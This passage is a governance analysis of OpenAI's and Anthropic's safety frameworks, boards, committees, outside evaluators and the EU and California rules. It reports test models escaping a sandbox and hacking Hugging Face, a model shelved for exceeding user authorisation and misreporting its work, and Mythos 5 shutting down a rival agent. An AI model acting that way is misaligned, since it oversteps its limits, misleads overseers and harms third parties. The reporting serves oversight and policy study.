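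In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document to its Preparedness Framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European law. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the first, partly because it leaves out the commitment to stop developing a model that becomes Critical. OpenAI presents the two as complementary and says the Preparedness Framework goes beyond what the law requires. The new document refers readers to the older one's appendix for details of who decides on releases, so Altman keeps the final say. Material changes to the new framework go to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", and OpenAI must publish them within 30 days. For changes to the Preparedness Framework, as for releases, the advisory group recommends and leadership decides.

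### The board that dismissed Altman

OpenAI's directors had power over Altman before the framework existed. Two episodes tested whether they could use it.

The first concerned a safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft, its largest investor, and that had to approve new uses of OpenAI's most advanced models. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without that approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to the *New York Times* in June 2024. Microsoft at first denied his account, then confirmed that it had tested an early version of the model before the safety board reviewed the tests. Keach Hagey writes in *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, that an OpenAI director learned of the tests from an employee in a hallway, after a board meeting at which Altman hadn't mentioned them. The missed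 approval was Microsoft's fault, so the episode is better evidence of how little the directors could find out than of misconduct by Altman.

On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors dismissed Altman and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They clearly had the authority, and unlike Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, Altman had no controlling stake. But Microsoft offered to hire him and any staff who followed, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them also stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

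The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the full report. According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm also found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and he rejoined the board.

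Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, disputed the emphasis. In a podcast that May, she said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. The accounts can be reconciled, because a director can stop trusting a chief executive over what he reports about safety without believing that any particular product is dangerous.

The directors used their strongest power when they dismissed Altman, but they could not make the dismissal last. The board needed a way to overrule him on a single decision without removing him.

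### The committee that can stop a release

OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman among its members. He left that September, when the company made it an independent oversight body. In February 2025, OpenAI said the committee could delay a major release until its safety concerns were resolved (OpenAI, 2025).

The committee's power became harder to remove that October, when OpenAI reorganised. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, now controls a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public mission. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who supervises charities in the state, agreed not to object to the reorganisation, on terms set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The committee belongs to the nonprofit and can order safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models",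 even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow release. On safety and security, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

The agreement also binds OpenAI in ways that a voluntary code would not. OpenAI cannot end it without the attorney general's written consent, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. The nonprofit must warn the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, obtained similar terms, according to Delaware News (2025).

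| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether an ambiguous model falls under the Preparedness Framework | Advisory group |
| Who sits on the advisory group and who chairs it | Chief executive or delegate |
| Whether to release a model and accept the remaining risk | Chief executive or delegate, though the board may reverse the decision |
| Whether to change the Preparedness Framework | Chief executive or delegate, after the group's advice |
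| Whether to halt a release that the thresholds permit | Safety and Security Committee |

Opinions differed on how much the committee would do. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, expected it to play a "pretty active role". Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

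The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that nobody had objected. Not For Private Gain, which reports the testimony, found it encouraging but noted that OpenAI hasn't disclosed which models the committee delayed or why.

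The committee belongs to the nonprofit, but most of its members also direct the business. In September 2026 Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not sit on the corporation's board, so every other member of his committee helped to direct the company they were checking. A director may have to ignore profit in one meeting and pursue it in the next, and the agreement requires annual training on these conflicting duties. It also required at least one more director, besides Kolter, to serve only the nonprofit by late October 2026. Ten months after the reorganisation OpenAI had not named one. It had appointed two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards, and both run companies that are OpenAI customers.

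Kolter can attend the corporation's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. But the committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff to oversee the company. INPO, the nuclear industry's inspectorate, could confront a utility's directors with findings from its own inspectors. Kolter's committee appears to depend mostly on what OpenAI's managers and staff choose to report, as the board did in 2023.

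### GPT-5.3-Codex and the power to interpret

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Altman said it was the first to reach High for hacking under the framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI law by releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws".

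The disputed safeguards protect against a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous. It argued that a model that was High for hacking needed these safeguards only if it also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work through a long series of actions without human direction. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

Read literally, the framework's text favours the Midas Project, though OpenAI's reading is not absurd. The list of safeguards for a model rated High for hacking requires protection against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment", with no condition about autonomy. The phrase that links hacking to long-range autonomy appears in the neighbouring column, which describes the risk. But another table lists a report on misalignment safeguards under long-range autonomy, so the drafters may have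 connected those safeguards with autonomy.

Under the framework, the advisory group decides whether a model is covered when that is unclear, and no outside body settles disputes about which safeguards a covered model needs. OpenAI therefore interpreted its own rule when the stricter reading would have been inconvenient. Clothing brands could not do this under the Bangladesh Accord, because unions could take disagreements over the contract to arbitrators.

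### Hugging Face and the Critical threshold

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broken into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain set out the sequence of events. On 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the models crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed hacking tests three days later. After the attack, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

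The framework's reviews mostly start from a planned deployment. OpenAI was testing these models, not preparing to release them that week, so it is unclear whether anyone had to take these decisions to the advisory group or Altman. The committee's remit under the California agreement is wider and includes model development, but it isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

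Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor its tests, creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He called the attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had found. The 2025 agreement requires senior executives to be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter and to give it timely information. Yet *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI answered the office's subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted documents.

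While dealing with the attack, OpenAI had to apply the strictest rule in its framework for the first time. The rule requires it to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that an unreleased model, Astra, might be Critical for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a training method based on rewards, for the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety.

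The rule evidently influenced a costly decision, but the halt was only partial, since some Astra training and tests continued under stricter security. OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it did not do so. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, according to Not For Private Gain. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical. OpenAI can argue that it had specified the necessary safeguards by then. However, it wrote them for a model that already existed, and it also judged whether they were good enough for training to resume.

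The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. The team assessed the most severe risks. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### A shelved release and a new review

Late in September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for reporting accurately on its work. Jain described a trade-off, because a model that never exceeds its instructions may also give up too easily when a task gets hard. Jain didn't mention the advisory group or the board's committee in the statement, which is quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

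This is good evidence that OpenAI's managers will hold back a finished product without a public order from the board. It is weaker evidence of how they would behave if safety conflicted sharply with sales, because the company also had a commercial reason to wait. Customers don't want software that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it has done.

In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a broader change. OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, use by its own staff, and public release, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. The review before staff use responds to the late testing that the Future of Life Institute had criticised that summer.

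The advisory group's part in the new reviews is uncertain, as OpenAI wrote only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the board's committee. A further change, from September, is also tentative. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a developer should have to document why a major training run is safe before continuing it. Ideally the document would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration and is still working on a framework to codify the practice. Until it does, OpenAI could drop the practice, which it has described in a blog post, more easily than one in its safety framework.

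### Three dismissals

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with the evaluator METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

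Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had authorised. A company that holds model weights and security plans needs enforceable confidentiality rules, and those rules apply to safety staff too. But if a researcher whose job included briefing an outside evaluator can lose that job over how he did it, colleagues will probably tell evaluators less, whether or not OpenAI intended that.

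The rules treat staff and leaders differently regardless of who is right. Staff have duties they can breach and managers who can dismiss them. The Preparedness Framework promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action" for anyone who violates it, which in principle includes Altman. But the framework lets him reject the advisory group's recommendation or accept a risk that the group considers too high, so he violates nothing by doing either. The directors could still dismiss him under ordinary company law, as they did in 2023. At Peach Bottom, too, the operators lost their jobs before anyone at head office did, but they had certainly broken the rules.

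### The outside assessors

On 16 November, five weeks after the dismissals, OpenAI signed agreements giving formal roles to METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Altman had pledged on 12 September to give independent evaluators the access an employee would have, after OpenAI's rival Anthropic made the same promise. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings during training.

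The assessors can see source code, unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, which is much more than outsiders usually get. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that critics thought this still fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. It also said that no standards exist yet for such arrangements and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

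The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the terms did not meet Altman's pledge. He quoted Apollo's account of the terms, under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned from staff unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal, which is valuable because readers then know that OpenAI withheld confirmation.

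The four assessors' published tasks cover models, training and safeguards, but not how Altman uses the advisory group's recommendations. An assessor could find that a safeguard doesn't work, but readers of its report might never learn whether the group had warned Altman. Von Arx's complaint about internal messages matters here because an assessor might find in them a warning that managers had dismissed.

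### Who should have the last word

One possible reform is to end leadership's power to override the advisory group. Altman has to think about investors, rivals and a possible stock market listing, which Not For Private Gain says OpenAI is reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner. The group only has to read the evidence and judge the danger. If it finds the safeguards inadequate, it is hard to see why someone with a commercial interest should be able to release the model anyway.

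This reform would achieve little on its own. Altman chooses the group's members and its chair, and the chair decides when members disagree, so the final say would pass from Altman to someone he had appointed for a year. The Safety and Security Committee would also need to appoint members whom Altman couldn't easily remove from their jobs, which would amount to creating a second executive for safety decisions.

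The case for one decision-maker is stronger than it may seem after 2023. The advisory group assesses risk but isn't asked to consider the full benefit of a release. A model that helps criminals hack may also help hospitals find flaws in their own systems before criminals do, and someone has to weigh the harm against the benefit. If a chief executive gets that judgement wrong, it is clear who is responsible, whereas members of a committee can blame one another.

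Being able to blame the chief executive helps only people who know about the decision and can do something about it. The framework commits OpenAI to publishing its reasoning for major releases, but not the group's advice, so the public might never learn that Altman had overridden it. No override is publicly known, and there may not have been one. Employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation and could notice a conflict with the decision. They can raise it internally, but after October they may hesitate to discuss it with an evaluator.

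A more limited change would keep Altman as the decision-maker and let him be stricter than the advisory group whenever he liked. If he wanted to be less strict, the decision would go automatically to the Safety and Security Committee before release, with the group's written reasons, and OpenAI would later disclose that he had overruled the group. The committee already has the power to stop the model, so the change would only ensure that it knew when to consider doing so. The overlap between the two boards would remain a weakness. OpenAI could adopt the change without waiting for a legislature or its competitors, since the framework lets Altman approve amendments himself.

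## Anthropic: a policy its own board can change

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, needs the board's consent to change the company's safety framework, whereas Sam Altman can approve changes to OpenAI's himself. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, before any other AI company had published one. By the time Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July 2026, the company had issued nine versions, five of them since February. One of those five removed the policy's best-known promise, to pause if safeguards weren't ready.

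### Who decides and who must agree

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Amodei and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model needed stronger safeguards and whether Anthropic could release it. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but didn't need the consent of either. The Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects most of the directors. Only the board could approve changes to the policy, after consulting the Trust.

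The officer who oversees compliance with the policy is a company insider. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, took over the post in October 2024 from Sam McCandlish, also a co-founder.

Version 3.0, from February 2026, gave the board and the Trust a larger role. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal model it thinks poses significant extra risk. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the board and the Trust must both approve a report if Anthropic's decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to that already posed by rivals' models. A veto makes sense here because a company in a race can nearly always find a rival that is doing worse.

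In April, version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The new version also formally required regular briefings for the trustees (Anthropic, 2026).

| Decision | Board | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a model, under the 2025 version | Informed | Informed |
| Risk Report that relies on marginal risk | Must approve | Must approve |
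| Outside review of a Risk Report | No stated role | May request it and must approve the reviewers |
| Change to the policy, under the 2025 version | Must approve | Consulted |

Staff can report a suspected breach through an anonymous channel. Under the 2025 version, these reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to board members if they concerned the officer. In February 2026 Anthropic added more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. Its announcement doesn't describe a separate route for complaints about the chief executive. Most employees can read the Risk Reports without redactions, which gives them some means of spotting a breach by top leaders. An outside party also checks once a year whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures.

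### The promise to pause

The original policy set out ascending AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of safeguards for models of a given capability. If a model reached the next level before that level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training or delay release. The company described this as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

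The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version's exception was broader. If a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own safeguards, provided it made the case for regulation to the US government. Both provisions were easy to miss, and Williams and Freund found the second in a footnote.

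Version 3.0 divides the old commitments into those Anthropic will keep whatever its rivals do and more demanding safeguards that it now recommends for the whole industry. The first group includes at least its existing ASL-3 protections against people who want help making chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic used to start with strict future safeguards that it could relax if competitors lagged, but it now starts with weaker ones that it will strengthen if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. It will also try to match a rival's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same.

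The recommendations include protecting model weights from state-backed thieves. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, they also call for protection against a company's own insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic has not bound itself to this standard, which is unusual among safety frameworks in treating the chief executive as a possible threat.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

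Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) concedes that part of the original plan failed. It turned out to be hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Claude passes most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can't argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that it is high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models were available before it ended. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but the US government became less interested in regulating AI.

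The highest levels might also have been impossible for one company to reach. The research organisation RAND concluded in a report that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined those levels loosely enough to pass, but thought this would defeat their purpose. Like the Frontier Model Forum, it objects to pausing while rivals carry on, and it adds that falling behind would leave it unable to do safety research. Williams and Freund also report the argument that a threshold which triggers an expensive pause gives a company a reason not to admit crossing it.

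Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself permanently, although it had always been able to revise the policy. The blogger thezvi accused Anthropic of breaking promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but ended up mostly in favour. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. They still thought the old promise had value because breaking it would have caused a scandal. A report in which the company admits to unacceptable risk and then defends going ahead will probably attract much less attention. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

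Their best criticism is that Anthropic could still have required the board to approve every release above a certain level of capability, or set a minimum budget for its safety goals. A board vote takes little time, and competitors' behaviour has no bearing on whether to hold one. Anthropic's argument about rivals may justify relaxing costly safeguards, but it doesn't explain why the policy leaves most releases to the chief executive.

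### Amending the rule instead of breaking it

Version 3.0 was the largest of several changes that Anthropic made as its own rules constrained it. In 2024 it finished a set of safety evaluations three days after the policy's three-month deadline. The next version extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. In May 2025, the month it first applied its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the standard's security measures no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders.

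The third case came just before the rewrite. Under the 2025 version, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case", a reasoned argument that it had controlled the risk from misaligned models. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but admitted that it was getting harder to be sure. Two weeks later, in version 3.0, Anthropic dropped the threshold and the requirement but kept a higher threshold, at which AI would double the pace of progress.

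Anthropic published and explained every change. It disclosed the late evaluations itself, and it wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 although the policy did not require one. The April 2026 amendments strengthened oversight. But an outsider who checked Anthropic's conduct only against the current text would find few breaches, for much the same reason that Rodrigues and Stegemoller found few waivers at companies that had loosened their ethics codes.

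### What Delaware law requires of the directors

Anthropic, like OpenAI's business, is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the company's mission. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, that mission is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

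Delaware's General Corporation Law doesn't rank these interests, and its test of whether directors have balanced them properly resembles the business judgment rule. Stockholders can sue over the balance but the public can't, and in a listed company a group of stockholders needs only $2 million of shares to sue. Anthropic's directors would probably win in court whether they released a risky model or shelved a profitable one, as long as they had weighed the interests carefully.

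Because of the board's discretion, a published policy does not normally bind later directors. The board adopted the Responsible Scaling Policy, and next year's directors can replace it by majority vote. No outsider has a contract that would hold Anthropic to version 2.2, of the kind unions had with brands under the Bangladesh Accord. A company that broke its policy while telling investors it was following the policy might face a claim for misleading them, but it can avoid that by amending the policy first.

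Directors could bind their successors more firmly through the company's charter. In the Quickturn case, the Delaware Supreme Court held that limits on a board's authority must appear there. Anthropic used its charter to give the Trust power to elect directors, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes, but kept its safety rules in a policy. There is a reasonable case for this choice, since the rules on biological weapons alone have changed several times as the science developed. A charter clause requiring the Trust's consent to any weakening of the policy would have kept much of the flexibility to update the rules. The Trust's surest way to block an amendment now is to replace the directors who support it.

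### The Trust and the founders after the share offering

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how two small groups now control the company. The Trust appoints and removes four of the seven directors. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, which include the election of the other three directors.

The founders vote through a company called Founder LLC, which owns a single special share. They decide by majority how to vote it, so any four of them control the result, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Public investors have one vote a share but can't win a general vote against the founders.

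The Trust's power makes Anthropic a controlled company under Nasdaq rules, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Anthropic has used the resulting exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on its nominating committee. The Trust exists to protect the public from commercial pressure, but its power has excused the company from a common safeguard against insiders.

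The trustees choose their successors. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who has led global health organisations, chairs the Trust. Its newest member, Anthropic announced, is Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi writes that the Trust still looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts" on the trustees' character and that the founders had helped to select the first trustees.

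### Who may stop a release

Anthropic's prospectus for investors is explicit about elections but much less so about decisions on models. It warns that the company's mission may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities, and that its decisions may conflict with investors' financial interests even in the long term. It describes a board committee on safety and risk, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. But Stokel-Walker found it unclear who would have the final say on releasing a powerful and possibly dangerous model, and Frazier had seen no explicit requirement that management defer to the board.

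OpenAI's agreement with California gives its safety committee written authority to halt a release. Anthropic's board surely has the same authority under ordinary company law, and it can dismiss Amodei. The difference is that nobody has to bring most releases to the board.

The Trust can't dismiss Amodei, as NDTV Profit notes. If the trustees wanted to stop a release, they would first have to learn about it, which the briefings should help with. They could then lobby the four directors they appoint. If that failed, they could replace those directors, and the new majority could overrule Amodei. This might work over months but seems too slow to stop a launch planned for the following week. The trustees have a quick veto only over a Risk Report that relies on marginal risk.

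It is also uncertain how far those four directors would go. The balancing rule appears to let a board dismiss a successful chief executive if it has considered stockholders' losses and judged the danger to the public to be greater. After OpenAI's board crisis, Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, was confident that nothing similar could happen at his company, and pointed out that directors chosen by the Trust still owe duties to stockholders. They do, but the rule appears to leave them more room than his remark suggests.

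### METR's evaluators inside Anthropic

Outsiders began to see more of Anthropic's decisions in October 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, the research nonprofit, would have access much like that of employees, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Bank examiners have similar access but more power, because their agencies can punish the banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

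METR published a review of Anthropic's latest *Risk Report* (2026) on 20 October. The August report covered the company's strongest released model, Mythos 5, and an unreleased model that its staff were using. The report raised the estimated risk of misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia, a Japanese technology publication. In one experiment, Mythos 5 shut down a competing AI agent that shared its workspace.

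METR's best guess was that the "low" risk rating was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the same methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

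Readers got a useful warning that Anthropic might not have given them, but they couldn't examine all the evidence for it, which is awkward for a policy that relies on Risk Reports. Redactions mattered again in November, when METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR found capabilities advancing at about twice their earlier pace, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and thought AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow this down.

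Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, thought the findings put Anthropic past its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. The estimate is uncertain, and hers was a personal reading of the policy. The February rewrite changed what Anthropic must do if a model crosses that threshold. Version 2.2 required, at minimum, security against theft by states. Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of aims that the company describes as nonbinding.

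The *Financial Times* reported on the eve of the share offering that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). On 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei announced in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

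The pause is good evidence that a company may stop even without a binding promise. It was also a sacrifice, because Anthropic had new public shareholders to satisfy. But version 3.1 of the policy, from April, had confirmed that Anthropic could pause whenever it thought fit, and it can presumably resume in the same way. Halting general release also doesn't in itself restrict how Anthropic's own staff use new models, which is where METR had found the acceleration.

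### Guardians who do too much

Most critics of the Trust fear that it will be too weak. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, argue that such bodies can also do harm by using their power. They call their members "self-appointed mission guardians" because investors supply the money but don't choose who decides how much profit to give up. Guardians who have no stake in the company and answer to nobody may hurt both investors and their own cause.

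The main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 these directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts followed, several American states sold their Unilever investments, and Unilever lost billions in market value. In 2022, despite the directors' decision, Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to sell Ben & Jerry's permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls.

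Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's dismissal of Altman in 2023, which nearly destroyed the company's business. Some of its most safety-minded researchers later left to found competitors.

Two cases are weak evidence for a general rule, and the OpenAI case is disputed. Fried and Reiter think safety was apparently part of the reason for the dismissal, but that is hard to reconcile with WilmerHale's findings. Nobody can know whether OpenAI would have been safer if the directors had done nothing.

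*Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, draws nearly the opposite lesson from Ben & Jerry's. It argues that the company's structure exposed its mission to an unchecked parent company, and that the law should impose duties on such parents like those directors owe. On this account, the directors failed because Unilever could get around them. Both accounts fit the facts, since the directors had enough power to challenge Unilever but not enough to win.

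Fried and Reiter think Anthropic is much less likely to suffer such a crisis because its designers included a "kill switch" that lets a supermajority of stockholders end the Trust and remove the directors it appointed. They expect this power to deter trustees from going too far, and they recommend it to other companies. An earlier forum post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, works through the voting thresholds in the company's charter as it stood before the offering and still raises the concern that stockholders could overrule the Trust.

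The share offering changed who is likely to have the final say. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders can overrule the Trust if employees side with them. Non-founder employees receive a special class of shares with votes on certain matters, mostly in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Those pledges may make them more sympathetic to the mission than ordinary investors would be. But they also work for Amodei, and at OpenAI the staff forced the directors to bring Altman back.

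The switch would be a good safeguard against trustees who had become reckless or foolish, but a worse one against a reckless chief executive, because the trustees could act against him only if his co-founders and staff tolerated it. Fried and Reiter expect the threat of removal to stop trustees from doing too much. A trustee deciding whether to block a dangerous but lucrative model can't know in advance whether the people holding the switch will consider that too much.

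## The EU code of practice and California's law: AI frameworks with legal force

Anthropic's board can change the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, but laws now apply to such policies. In July 2025 the European Union published a code of practice that AI developers can sign to help show that they comply with its AI Act. In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Unlike the White House and Seoul pledges, both are backed by a public authority that can pursue a company for breaking the rules.

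### An optional code and a compulsory law

The AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents*. Article 53 sets transparency and copyright rules for all of them. Article 55 adds duties for the few whose models pose "systemic risk", which broadly means a danger of large-scale harm. These companies must assess and reduce the risk and report serious incidents. The Act states the duties briefly, and the code describes in detail how a company can meet them.

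Two of the code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, correspond to Article 53, and the third, on safety and security, corresponds to Article 55. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains on its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that companies that sign the code can demonstrate compliance by following it. It promises them less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods would bring. But the safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

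A signatory can withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The AI Act would still apply, so withdrawing would achieve much less than it did for Northern & Shell, whose exit released its newspapers from the industry's rules.

### Duties for boards and executives

The safety chapter's Commitment 8 requires each company to define who is responsible for systemic risk "across all levels of the organisation". Its main term is the "management body", the part of a company that sets strategy, runs the business (its executive function) and supervises the people who run it (its supervisory function). In an American company, these functions correspond roughly to the top executives and the board of directors.

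| Responsibility | Who should hold it | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body | The company must assign the task to it specifically |
| Managing the risks and responding to incidents | Executives who run research or products | They assign parts of the work to operational managers |
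| Supporting and monitoring that work, including risk assessments | At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer | This person must not also run research or products |
| Telling the overseers whether the system is adequate | Someone such as a head of internal audit | An internal audit function supports this person, with outside checks as appropriate |

The code presumes that a company has met this part of the commitment if it does all of this in a way that suits its risks. A company can organise itself differently, but must then show that its arrangement works. Small companies get simpler versions. The management body must also check whether the people responsible have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

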